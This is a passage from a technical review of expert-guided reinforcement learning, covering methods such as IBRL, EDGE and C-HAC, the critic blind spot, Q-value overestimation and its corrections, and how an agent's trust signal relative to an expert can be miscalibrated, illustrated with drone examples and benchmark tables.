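$$\check{Q}(s,a) = Q_{\min}(s,a) - \kappa\left[Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)\right]$$

It then chooses at random, and the expert acts with probability

$$p(s) = \sigma\left(\frac{\check{Q}(s,a^E) - \check{Q}(s,a)}{\tau}\right),$$

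where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that DIIQN also uses, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the probability changes with the gap. Suppose three critics rate the expert's command at 6, 9 and 12 and the agent's at 9, 10 and 11, as in the earlier example. With $\kappa = 1$, the cautious ratings are 0 and 7. With $\tau = 5$, the expert acts about one time in five, whereas a rule that always took the higher rating would never let it act here.

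The table gives the final returns after a million training steps. For the learners, each figure is the average over the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Tanks (FourTank) | Furnace (GlassFurnace) | Aircraft (Plane3DCircle) | Running (CheetahRun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 246 | 4,315 | 4,766 | 291 |
| No expert (SAC) | 243.1 | 5,406 | −6,099 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | 239.4 | 5,413 | 9,536 | 813.5 |
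| Jump-start, gradual | 239.0 | 5,405 | 9,291 | 817.5 |
| Jump-start, warm start | 237.2 | 5,409 | 9,651 | 773.5 |
| Residual control | 250.4 | 5,424 | 3,211 | 738.8 |
| EDGE | 242.7 | 5,416 | 9,409 | 751.2 |

Two statements in the paper don't fit these numbers. It says the FourTank expert achieves 98 per cent of the return SAC achieves alone, but the expert's 246 is slightly higher than SAC's 243.1. The 98 per cent is the expert's share of the best learner's return, 250.4. The paper also concludes that no expert-guided method beat the expert on FourTank or GlassFurnace, but residual control narrowly beat it on FourTank, and every learner beat it on GlassFurnace, including the one without an expert.

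### The critic blind spot

When the critic rates the expert's action above the agent's, IBRL executes the expert's action. It therefore collects no new data on the agent's action in that state, even though the agent's policy learns from the critic's ratings of the agent's actions. Berthelot and colleagues call this the *critic blind spot*.

Suppose the drone's command is worth 60 and the autopilot's 58, but the critic rates them at 55 and 58. IBRL then executes the autopilot's command every time it reaches this state. Each execution adds evidence for the rating of 58, but the mistaken 55 stays roughly the same. Older data and data from similar actions may still shift it.

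Hu and colleagues had already described an extreme case, in which the critic is a table and the best action's value never changes if it starts below the value of the expert's action. Their remedy was a "soft" version of IBRL, which chooses randomly between the agent's action and the expert's, with a higher probability for the one with the higher value. It worked better than the original when the robot received exact positions as input. They found it unnecessary with camera images, possibly because each update to a deep image network changes many values at once.

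EDGE's random choice serves the same purpose. Berthelot and colleagues prove that if the gap in ratings stays below some limit, EDGE chooses the agent's action on at least a minimum share of visits to every state. But that share can be tiny. On CheetahRun, where $\tau$ was tuned to 0.17, a gap of 2 in the expert's favour would mean that EDGE chose the agent's action on about one visit in 130,000.

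The evidence that the blind spot does harm comes from FourTank, where IBRL scored 239.4 and the learner without an expert scored 243.1, a difference of 1.5 per cent. Over 50 runs per method, the averages were 239.7 and 244.0 (one-sided test, p = 0.031). The researchers identified the problem after seeing which methods did badly on which tasks, so this test does not independently confirm it. Both jump-start methods also scored below the learner without an expert, though neither picks actions by their ratings. IBRL's shortfall may therefore have a more general cause, such as a memory full of the expert's data.

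The result did not replicate on GlassFurnace, where IBRL scored slightly higher than the learner without an expert (p = 0.995 on the same one-sided test). Berthelot and colleagues then narrowed their claim to experts that reach at least about 90 per cent of the learner's return. The narrower claim is plausible, because an agent soon overtakes a weaker expert and then executes its own actions, but FourTank is the only task that supports it.

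They also tried to find out which part of IBRL was responsible for the shortfall. A variant that kept the hard choice between actions but dropped IBRL's learning target finished between IBRL and the learner without an expert. They attribute most of the shortfall to the target and the rest to the hard choice. But the variant also switched to cautious ratings, so it changed two things at once. According to the paper's appendix, almost all the variants tested on FourTank finished between about 240 and 245, and differences that small can't be distinguished from chance.

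If the attribution is right, that part of the problem could also affect query-only agents, which never hand over control. A designer can still put the expert's action into their learning target without anyone executing it.

The aircraft task gave clearer differences. Here the researchers combined two ways of rating actions with two ways of choosing between them and trained each combination for 300,000 steps:

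| Rating used | Always take the higher | Choose at random, favouring the higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the critics | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Cautious rating | 5,468 | 6,230 |

Either change was enough to avoid most of the loss. But the complete IBRL method, which always takes the higher-rated action, reached 9,536 after a million steps and beat EDGE, so on this task that rule may slow learning without doing lasting harm.

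### The mirror case

A query-only agent has the opposite gap in its data. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the benchmark did not test it.

| Who acts | Fresh evidence on the agent's action | Fresh evidence on the expert's action |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever has the higher rating (IBRL) | Only where the agent's rating is higher | Only where the expert's rating is higher |
| A random choice (EDGE) | In a share $1-p$ of visits | In a share $p$ of visits |
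| Always the agent (query-only) | On every visit | None, unless the agent does something similar |

The two gaps cause different problems. IBRL's affects values that the agent's policy learns from, so the policy itself can get worse. A query-only agent has good data on its own actions and can go on learning as if there were no expert. Its errors are in the value gap and in any trust signal or imitation rule that uses it. These errors can affect every state the agent visits, not just those where the expert's action has the higher rating.

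Mistakes that favour the agent are more likely to last than mistakes that favour the expert. Suppose a drone's command is worth 56 and the autopilot's is worth 60, and the drone uses a Q-filter, so it imitates the autopilot only when the critic rates the autopilot's command higher than its own. If the critic rates the autopilot's command too high, at 70, the drone's commands move towards the autopilot's. The drone then collects data on similar commands, and the rating falls towards 60. If the critic instead rates the autopilot's command too low, at 50, the drone keeps using its own commands and appears to be ahead by 6 when it is behind by 4. More flying makes the estimate of 56 more precise but doesn't correct the 50.

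Using IBRL's learning target without executing the expert's action adds another risk, because an untested rating can raise the value of a command the drone did carry out. In the earlier example of a temporal-difference update, the critic rated the drone's next command at 57.5, which gave a target of 56.8. If the critic rates the autopilot's next command at 60, the target becomes 59.3. IBRL would execute the autopilot's command in that next state and so test the rating, but a query-only drone would not.

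The target also changes the continuation policy to one that executes the higher-rated action at every later step, even when that action is the expert's. A drone that always flies itself will never follow this policy, so the values don't describe its actual flights.

Even so, the closest available experiment is encouraging. Hu and colleagues trained simulated robot arms, removing each use of the expert in turn. When the expert's actions appeared only in the learning target and the robot never executed them, it learned more slowly because it took longer to find good actions. Removing them from the target but still executing them did more harm. An expert can therefore help considerably even if its actions are never executed. However, the robot's memory already contained human demonstrations, so the critic was trained on real evidence about actions like the expert's. The experiment also measured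 how often the robot succeeded, not whether the critic correctly compared the robot's action with the expert's.

### Supplying the missing evidence

The simplest remedy is to use logs of the autopilot's own flights. Their coverage is limited, and they help only if the logged autopilot behaves like the one the drone now queries, which is no longer the case once the autopilot has been retuned.

Relying on such data can work well but is risky, as warm-start jump-starting shows. In this method, the expert fills the memory and then never acts again. It had the best result on the aircraft task, but when Berthelot and colleagues deliberately mistuned the training expert, the method's return fell to −6,590, compared with −4,745 for EDGE, which also failed. On CheetahRun, it lost most of its score when the expert was mistuned, while no other expert-guided method had a comparable drop.

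Each outcome must be stored with the action that produced it. In one variant of EDGE, the memory stored the agent's proposed action even when the expert had acted, so the agent's action got credit for the expert's results. On FourTank, this cut the return to about 210. The reverse error would occur if a query-only drone stored the autopilot's command with the outcome of the drone's own command.

In a simulator, engineers can try the autopilot's command without affecting the original flight. The program copies the complete state, including the autopilot's internal state, executes the command in the copy for one step, saves the reward and next state, and discards the copy. Such a branch needs only one step because temporal-difference learning estimates the later rewards, so branching at every step would roughly double the simulation work. Longer branches can also test the critic's comparison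 directly. Both uses depend on how accurate the simulator is, especially in unusual states such as a steep bank in a crosswind.

The remaining option is to let the expert act occasionally on the real machine, which slightly relaxes the query-only rule. If a drone makes ten decisions a second and executes the autopilot's command at one per cent of them, chosen at random, an hour of flight gives 360 examples from the states the drone visits. Engineers may prefer to allow these trials only in calm conditions, but the comparison would then remain untested in dangerous states, where mistakes do the most harm. By contrast, the override in CCGE executes the expert's action where the critic is unsure about it.

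### What the agent gains when the expert acts

Executing the expert's actions provides more than evidence about values, as the results on the aircraft task suggest. Learning without an expert earned −6,099, while most expert-guided methods earned over 9,000. Episodes end early if the aircraft crashes, so a learner that keeps crashing gets little experience of the rest of the circle. The expert earned only 4,766 by itself, but that was enough to give the learners useful experience to improve on.

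A query-only agent starts out in much the same states as a learner without an expert. But it can imitate the expert's suggestions, as DAgger does, so it wouldn't necessarily end up at −6,099. How close it would get to 9,000 is unknown.

Stored data don't always make up for an expert that never acts. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) extends IBRL to teams of simulated robots. In one task, three robots have to lift a package on a beam and carry it to a goal. They get a reward only if they succeed, and the attempt ends if they drop the package. Two methods that replayed or imitated stored demonstrations succeeded in at most about 1 per cent of attempts. The extended IBRL, which also let policies trained on those demonstrations act during training, succeeded in 42 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the demonstrator.

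In an easier navigation task, the method that replayed demonstrations eventually did slightly better than the extended IBRL, although it took 122,000 steps to overtake the imitation policy, compared with 47,000 for the extended IBRL. Replaying stored data may therefore be enough if the agent can reach the goal by exploring on its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of executing the expert's actions, because the extended IBRL also used the imitation policies in its learning target and trained three critics per robot instead of one.

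For a car or a drone, executing the expert's action can also prevent damage during training. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents C-HAC, a method for a simulated car. A person first supervises the car and takes over when necessary, and the car learns a human-guided policy from these interventions. A copy of that policy then continues to learn from rewards. The human-guided policy serves as the expert, and the copy may drive only if it is sufficiently likely to do better than the expert.

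The critic estimates a mean return $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each policy's action. The probability that the copy's action is better is then

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,a^E)}{\sqrt{\sigma(s,a)^2 + \sigma(s,a^E)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the standardised gap into a probability, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The copy drives if $P$ exceeds 0.85. For an agent's action with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and an expert's with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, $P$ is about 0.62. The human-guided policy would drive, though a comparison of means alone would choose the copy.

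Li and colleagues compared three versions at the start of the second stage. Performance fell by 70 per cent when the learning policy always drove, by 50 per cent when the car followed the action with the higher mean, and by 20 per cent with the full confidence rule. Over all of training, C-HAC averaged 176 collisions, compared with about 7,400 for the same base algorithm without human guidance. C-HAC's results come from only three training runs, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the three declines.

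The standard deviations in this formula describe how much returns vary, not how uncertain the critic's estimates are. They can therefore be large for a familiar but risky manoeuvre and small for an action nobody has tried. Li and colleagues also give a lower bound on the return of the shared driving, but the printed formula can't be right, because at the threshold they used, assuming a higher limit on the uncertainty increases the guaranteed improvement over the human-guided policy.

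A query-only car could calculate the same $P$ at every step. But unless something changed its behaviour when $P$ was low, it would be like the version that lost 70 per cent.

### How long should the expert act?

Even among methods that execute the expert's actions, it matters how long the expert stays in control. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross intersections that had no traffic lights. The expert was the simulator's own traffic controller, which had access to the exact state of every vehicle. During training, it took over when the agent's uncertainty was high compared with recent values, drove for a fixed number of steps, and then could not intervene again for a fixed number of steps. A budget limited the share of training steps in which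 the expert could act. The agent always drove alone in the final tests.

| Expert's turn and pause | Budget | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step, then 1 step | 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 steps, then 5 steps | 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 5 steps, then 5 steps | 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 5 steps with early return, then 5 steps | 75% | 72.1% | 59.3% |

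Executing the expert for single steps brought no clear benefit. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that one step of a lane change doesn't show the agent the whole manoeuvre. Rare single-step trial executions have the same limitation. They give the critic an example of the expert's action, but don't show the agent what the expert could have achieved with several actions in a row.

An agent with a budget of 75 per cent for expert help did worse than one that had never had an expert. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. The result would also fit the blind spot, since an agent that seldom acts gets little evidence about its own actions. The differences are uncertain because each setting had only three training runs, and the standard deviations were mostly between 3 and 9 percentage points.

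The early return in the last row uses a comparison much like C-HAC's. The agent gets control back once the probability that its action beats the expert's passes a threshold, which falls with each step the expert drives. For example, a threshold that starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth at every step would fall to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. An agent with a probability of 0.62 would then get control back after four steps without any new evidence in its favour. This rule recovered most of the lost performance with the larger budget, but made the results slightly worse with a budget of 50 per cent.

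An agent can also come to depend on the expert if the expert's actions are executed too readily. In another robot task from Zhang and colleagues, two robots had to guide a ball through a narrow corridor. In a version close to the original IBRL, the team's return was −81.6 when the critics could still choose between each robot's own action and the imitation policy's. It fell to −111.6 when the robots had to rely on their own policies, though this average varied a lot between runs. The critics had kept selecting the imitation policy's action in the corridor, and nothing in the training moved the robots' own policies towards it.

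The solution was to add a penalty for differing from the imitation policy, weighted by a smooth version of the Q-filter. With this penalty, the return was about −69 whether or not the critics could choose. The penalty requires only the expert's suggested action, so a query-only agent could use it too, provided its critic rates that action reasonably accurately.

### A warning that nobody acts on

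If the drone's trust signal drops to 0.05 two seconds before it hits a mast, the log entry will be useful to engineers, but the signal can prevent the crash only if the drone or its operator acts on it.

The drone could act on the signal without executing the expert's command, by slowing down, climbing, landing or calling a pilot. After training, Abouelazm and colleagues made their car brake to a stop whenever the predicted returns of its chosen action varied more than they had in 90 per cent of the cases in a validation set. Success in dense traffic rose from about 74 to 76 per cent, a small gain given how much the results varied. The trigger used only the agent's own uncertainty, so the test doesn't show how well a comparison with an expert would have worked. The response also has to suit the situation, because stopping before an intersection is usually safe, but stopping in the middle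 of one may cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

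## Why do agents overrate their own actions?

A low trust signal can help prevent a crash, but signals based on a value gap tend to be too high. This is because the agent proposes an action that the critic rates highly, while the expert picks its action without using the critic. Every critic makes errors, so an agent that looks for high ratings will often find an action whose rating is too high.

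### Ten equally good commands

Suppose the drone chooses among ten candidate commands and the autopilot suggests an eleventh. All eleven are worth 10. The critic's estimate for each command has an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drone proposes the candidate with the highest estimate.

That estimate averages about 11.5 because the drone picks the command with the most favorable error. The autopilot's command is not selected this way, so its estimate averages 10. The value gap averages about +1.5, although the drone has gained nothing. The drone's command is also rated higher in 10 of 11 cases, because each of the eleven commands is equally likely to have the highest estimate and only one of them is the autopilot's.

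The effect grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Drone's average apparent lead | Cases in which its command has the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

It can also give the worse command the higher rating. If the autopilot's command is worth 11 and the ten candidates are still worth 10 each, the drone's command is rated higher in about two cases out of three.

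Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated errors of this kind and likewise found a bias that grew with the number of actions. They also proved that the bias can arise even when the errors are not independent. If the estimates for $m$ equally good actions are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this minimum is a third of a point.

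Training for most drone controllers gradually adjusts the actor's output towards commands that the critic rates higher, instead of listing ten candidates. This is also a search for high ratings, but a neural network makes similar errors for similar commands, so a thousand nearly identical candidates offer far fewer than a thousand chances of an error that inflates a rating. A policy that has only copied recorded flights has not searched the critic's ratings, so no search has inflated the ratings of its actions.

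### What the corrections remove

Statisticians knew about this bias long before reinforcement learning existed. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) traces the study of it to 1961 work on order statistics, and *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) mentions studies of it in economics, decision-making and auctions. In an auction, the highest bid often comes from the bidder who has overestimated the prize the most.

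Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, makes the same selection every time it computes a training target, because the target uses the highest rating in the next state:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the resulting overestimation as a prime source of the failures that researchers had met when they combined Q-learning with neural networks. They considered a state with $m$ actions whose ratings are off by random amounts, spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Selecting the highest rating can then inflate the target by as much as

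$$\gamma\,\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

With ten actions, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 0.8. They also gave an example in which the bias leads to a worse policy no matter how long training lasts.

Bootstrapping increases the overestimation because each target includes the inflation in the next state's ratings. If selection adds 0.1 to every target, the ratings end up 10 too high at a discount factor of 0.99. A critic whose ratings were all 10 too high would still rank actions correctly, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, but in practice the inflation differs between states and actions. They also distinguish overestimation from deliberate optimism of the kind CCGE uses. Deliberate optimism adds a bonus where the critic is uncertain, whereas overestimation appears after training on data, in ratings that look well supported.

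#### Using a second critic

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed training two critics and separating the choice of an action from its rating. When the first critic learns, it picks the next action, but the second critic supplies that action's value:

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q_2\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right)$$

Here, $\arg\max$ means the action with the highest rating. If the two critics make independent errors, the second has no tendency to overrate the action the first one chooses. In the example with ten commands, the second critic's rating of that action averages 10, so the drone's apparent lead disappears.

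Double Q-learning can underestimate instead, because the target should be the *best* action's value and the first critic sometimes picks a worse action. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 9, with the same random errors as before. The first critic picks the worse action about 24 per cent of the time, so the second critic's ratings of its choices average 9.76. Using a single critic to both choose and rate would give an average of 10.20. This problem affects a trust signal less, since the signal depends on the value of the action the agent proposes, whether or not that action is the best available.

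The 2015 algorithm, Double DQN, applied the idea to deep networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues first showed that DQN, the standard algorithm, overestimated its returns in several Atari games. In two extreme cases, its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network as its second critic. This adds little computation, but it means that the two critics share many errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second critic's estimate for the drone's chosen command would average about 11.2, so most of the false lead would remain.

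In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the overestimation that remains in practice by subtracting the returns that trained agents achieved from the returns that their networks had predicted. Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents scored nothing.

They then trained two value functions in place of one network and its older copy. When the two functions shared all but the final layer, the agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47. Two separate networks often produced estimates that were too low. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further but substantially harmed the agents' performance.

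On a standard average of scores across the games, the two versions with shared layers did 31 and 32 per cent better than Double DQN. The version with separate networks, which had the most independent critics, did only 23 per cent better. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that sharing layers helps the networks to learn, so a designer has to weigh independence against good training. Their measure of overestimation covers only actions that the agent carried out, so a critic could do well on it and still misjudge an expert's action that nobody executed.

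#### Taking the lower rating

TD3, an actor-critic algorithm from 2018, also trains two critics but uses the lower of their two ratings in its target. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes this as a way to reduce overestimation, and it does. But it doesn't make the comparison with an expert fair. The following table applies each method to the ten equal commands, assuming that the first critic picks the drone's command and that the critics' errors are independent:

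| Rating used in the comparison | Drone's command | Autopilot's command | Drone's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic's | 11.54 | 10.00 | 1.5 |
| Second critic's | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| Lower of the two | 9.95 | 9.44 | 0.5 |

The first critic usually rates the drone's command higher than the second does, so taking the lower rating usually means using the second critic's, which is fair. The autopilot's command wasn't chosen using either critic's ratings, so taking the lower one only underrates it. Using the lower ratings therefore removes almost all of the overestimation of the drone's command but still gives it a false lead over the autopilot's.

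The lead is larger if the critics' errors are correlated, reaching about 1.1 at a correlation of 0.5. Correlated errors are likely in this design because, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, both critics learn from the same data and are trained towards the same target.

### More candidates, less success

A critic can also cause harm without further training if an agent uses it to choose among proposed actions. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from September 2026 involving vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of robot movements. Such a model can propose several sequences for the same situation, so a simple way to improve it is to execute the one a critic rates highest.

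This was tested with MolmoAct2, a model with 5.5 billion parameters, on simulated tasks such as moving objects. The critic was an ensemble of ten networks trained on the robot's earlier attempts. To keep the ratings cautious, each was set to the ensemble's average minus half the standard deviation.

The table gives the success rate for each group of tasks, with the predicted advantage in brackets. The predicted advantage is the chosen sequence's rating minus the average rating of all candidates.

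| Task group | No selection | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% (0.224) | 2.0% (0.344) | 0.6% (0.446) |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% (0.218) | 0.0% (0.309) | 0.0% (0.359) |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% (0.253) | 1.2% (0.363) | 0.2% (0.438) |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% (0.105) | 0.0% (0.137) | 0.0% (0.166) |

The predicted advantage rises in every row as success collapses. The rise is not evidence of improvement, because the highest of 16 random numbers is usually further above the average than the highest of four. If ratings are normally distributed, going from four candidates to 16 should multiply the advantage by about 1.7, and in the table it is multiplied by 1.6 to 2.0.

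Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to rare candidates that the critic overrates. All the candidates came from the same model, but a larger set is more likely to include an unusual one, and the critic had little data on unusual sequences.

But rare bad candidates alone can't fully explain the size of the drop. If an attempt failed only when the robot executed a disastrous sequence, and the critic picked one whenever it was among the four candidates, success on the Goal tasks would fall to $0.754^4$, or about 32 per cent, and on the Object tasks to about 47 per cent. The actual rates were 10.4 and 1.0 per cent. Bad choices probably also made later choices worse, for example by moving the robot into positions unfamiliar to both the model and the critic. A fault in the experiment could have a similar effect, though Kim and colleagues checked that they had loaded the right critic, ranked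 the candidates in the right direction and sampled them independently.

Selection by a critic sometimes works better than this. With a different model, SmolVLA, the same procedure raised success from 76.6 to 78.0 per cent on one group of tasks and from 89.6 to 90.6 on another, and made almost no difference on two more. Those figures use whichever number of candidates worked best for each group. The MolmoAct2 critic also helped when it was used only to adjust the model's movements slightly. *Adjoint Guidance Flow*'s own method, which uses the critic in this way, raised the robot's success rate by about one percentage point over no guidance, a statistically significant gain. The critic's ratings seem to have been good enough for actions close to the model's usual behaviour, but misleading for actions further from it.

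None of these tests included an expert. If the robot had also used the same critic to compare each chosen sequence with an expert's, its trust signal would probably have risen as its performance got worse.

### Errors that remain after correction

#### Unfamiliar states

A critic can fit all its data perfectly and still overrate actions elsewhere. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that were equally good in every state. They gave a curve-fitting program the exact value of each action at a few states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten fitted curves was still above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve, which passed through every data point, was further off between the points.

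A drone trained mostly in still air may have the same problem in a crosswind. Its critic's error on the stored flights can be close to zero even though, in the crosswind, the actor finds commands that the critic rates far too highly. Low training error is therefore weak evidence that a trust signal will be reliable in a new situation.

#### Shared errors in an ensemble

Averaging several critics reduces only the part of the error that differs between them. In the ten-command example, averaging ten critics with independent errors would reduce the drone's false lead from 1.5 to about 0.5. If the critics' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the lead would still be about 1.4.

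Kim and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the spread, but this doesn't remove the shared error either, because an error that all the critics make doesn't increase the spread. Using this penalty with an ensemble of ten critics did not prevent the collapse, though their results don't show how much of it came from shared errors.

#### A reward that leaves something out

The agent can also look better than the expert because the reward omits something the expert cares about. In the waypoint task, the drone loses 0.1 at every step and gains 100 for arriving. If the direct route takes 50 steps but passes low over a crowd, a human pilot would fly around the crowd and take 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth about 56.6 and the detour about 50.2, so the drone's route scores about 6.4 higher even with a perfectly accurate critic.

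The trust signal estimates which action earns more reward, but the operator wants to know which action is better. If the reward doesn't match what the operator wants, the agent can rate a worse action above the expert's without overestimating the reward it earns, and neither a second critic nor more data would correct this. A large and persistent gap in the agent's favour may therefore be a reason to examine the reward, especially if the expert is a person who knows the task well.

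### How overrating removes a correction

An inflated rating does more harm if it also controls how the agent learns. With a Q-filter, for example, the agent imitates the expert only where the critic rates the expert's action higher than the agent's own. If a drone's command is worth 56 and the autopilot's is worth 60, but the critic rates them at 62 and 60, the drone won't imitate the autopilot's better command.

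1. The value gap is +2, so the filter switches imitation off in this state.
2. The actor now learns only from the critic, which is the source of the mistake.
3. The actor moves towards commands with even higher ratings and settles on one that the critic rates at 64, though it is worth only 54.
4. The gap grows to +4, which keeps imitation switched off, while the drone's real disadvantage has grown from 4 to 6.

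The critic's error has removed imitation, which would have pulled the drone's command back towards the autopilot's. Imitation was the only influence on the actor that didn't depend on the critic's rating of the drone's command.

The drone carries out its own commands, so experience can break this loop. If the drone flies the overrated command often enough, the rating falls towards 54 and the filter switches imitation on again. The loop lasts longer in rare situations, where the drone gets little new evidence. It can also continue if the actor changes so fast that it finds a new overrated command before the critic corrects its rating of the last one. If engineers stop training the critic but keep training the actor, nothing corrects the ratings.

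In the earlier case where the autopilot's command is worth 11 and the drone's candidates are worth 10, the filter would switch imitation off in about two out of three states, although imitation would help in all of them. Nair and colleagues intended imitation to fade as the agent improves, but it would also fade if the actor became better at finding the critic's errors. An engineer who sees it fade therefore can't assume that the agent has improved.

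### When experts are judged by their own labels

A similar circularity can arise in judging the experts. In preference-based reinforcement learning, experts choose the better of two recorded behaviours, and a reward model learns to assign higher scores to the behaviours they prefer. This model replaces a hand-written reward. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) consider a mix of experts, some of whom are reliable, some of whom answer at random, and some of whom consistently prefer the worse behaviour.

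Their method learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$ together with the reward model $R$. The predicted probability that the expert prefers behaviour $\tau_i$ to behaviour $\tau_j$ is

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha_k\left[R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j)\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier formulas. If an expert's answers agree with the reward model, its trust value rises. If they are unrelated to the model, it tends towards zero. If they consistently contradict the model, it becomes negative, and the method then reverses the expert's answers and learns from them too.

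But the reward model learned from those same answers. Suppose it scores one behaviour 2 points above another and an expert has a trust value of 1. The predicted probability that the expert prefers the first behaviour is about 0.88. If the first behaviour instead scores 2 points below the second and the trust value is −1, the product of the score difference and the trust value is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88. The preference data fit both versions equally well, but an agent trained on the second version would pursue the opposite of the intended goal.

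Hosseini and colleagues tested which version training produces, using simulated experts and 200 runs for each mixture. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Four experts | Large random reward differences at the start | No reward differences at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

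If the reward model initially scores all behaviours equally, all the experts have equal influence at first, and the majority determines which behaviours the model learns to score higher. Experts who agree with the majority then gain trust. If the model starts with large random differences in its scores, it rates some behaviours higher before it has seen any answers. Experts who happen to agree with those random scores gain trust, and their answers then reinforce the scores.

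With ten experts, the version that started from zero succeeded in about 99 per cent of runs when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, but failed when reliable experts were in the minority. In the failed runs, it gave reliable experts negative trust values and reversed experts positive ones. Clearly separated trust values therefore showed that the method had divided the experts into groups, but not which group was reliable. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside reference points to determine this, but leave that to future work.

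These trust values apply to experts, whereas the drone's trust signal applies to its own commands. The drone can also check its critic's estimates against the reward the environment returns for each command it carries out. It gets no reward for the autopilot's command, so it can't check the critic's estimate of that command in the same way.

### Too little confidence

An agent is *overconfident* if its trust signal is higher than its actions justify and *underconfident* if the signal is lower. Both terms concern the agent's action relative to the expert's, so underestimating a value can also cause overconfidence. For example, a drone can become overconfident if a pessimistic critic underestimates the value of the autopilot's command because that command has never been executed.

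The same pessimism causes underconfidence if the agent's action is the unfamiliar one. Suppose engineers train a drone's critic on a year of autopilot flights, and the drone then finds a better way to turn. The new turn is worth 60 and the autopilot's is worth 52. The critic's average estimates are correct, but their standard deviation is 10 for the new turn and 1 for the autopilot's. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives the new turn a score of 50 and the autopilot's a score of 51, so the autopilot's turn ranks higher.

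If the drone then imitates the autopilot, it flies its own new turn less often and collects less evidence about it. This resembles the critic blind spot, although the expert never acts. *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* (Ren, Zhu and Hu, 2021) describes a related danger in theory, showing that underestimation can create several stable solutions that are not optimal, so training may settle on one and stop improving.

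An underconfident agent can therefore stay close to a mediocre expert for a long time. The aircraft task suggests how much reward this could lose, since the learner that had to stay close to the inadequate PID controller earned only about a third as much as the other expert-guided learners. The method's fixed bound limited that learner, rather than a faulty trust signal, but an agent that always deferred to the expert would face much the same limit.

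### Which error costs more?

During training, an overconfident agent loses the expert's guidance but continues to learn from rewards. Rewards alone may be enough on an easy task. On a task where unaided learners almost never succeed, such as stacking blocks, losing the guidance early could prevent any learning. An underconfident agent usually reaches the expert's level more safely, then has trouble getting past it. Underconfidence therefore does little harm if the expert is nearly optimal, but more harm the worse the expert is.

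In operation, the costs depend on what the signal controls. Let $C_o$ be the cost of relying on the agent when the expert's action was better, and $C_u$ the cost of rejecting the agent's action when it was the better one. If $p$ is the probability that the agent's action is better, relying on it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_o}{C_o + C_u}.$$

If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly trusting the drone causes a crash, with a loss of 99, and wrongly rejecting its command causes a detour, with a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.99.

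Overconfidence is also harder to notice than underconfidence. An operator who investigates an underconfident drone's false alarms will find that its commands were fine, but an overconfident drone gives no alarm, so the operator may not learn of the problem until the drone crashes.

A high threshold protects only if $p$ is an accurate probability. Engineers might estimate $p$ by counting how often the critic rates the drone's command above the autopilot's. But if the drone picks the highest-rated of a hundred candidates, each only as good as the autopilot's command, and the critic's errors are independent, the drone's command would get the higher rating in 100 of 101 cases. That is just over 99 per cent, enough to pass the threshold for the crash.

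## How can the self-assessment be tested and corrected?

The 99 per cent in that example is how often the critic rates the drone's command above the autopilot's. The threshold is meant to apply to how often the drone's command really is at least as good. Engineers can't get that number from the critic alone, so they have to compare the trust signal with outcomes.

### What a rating of 0.9 should mean

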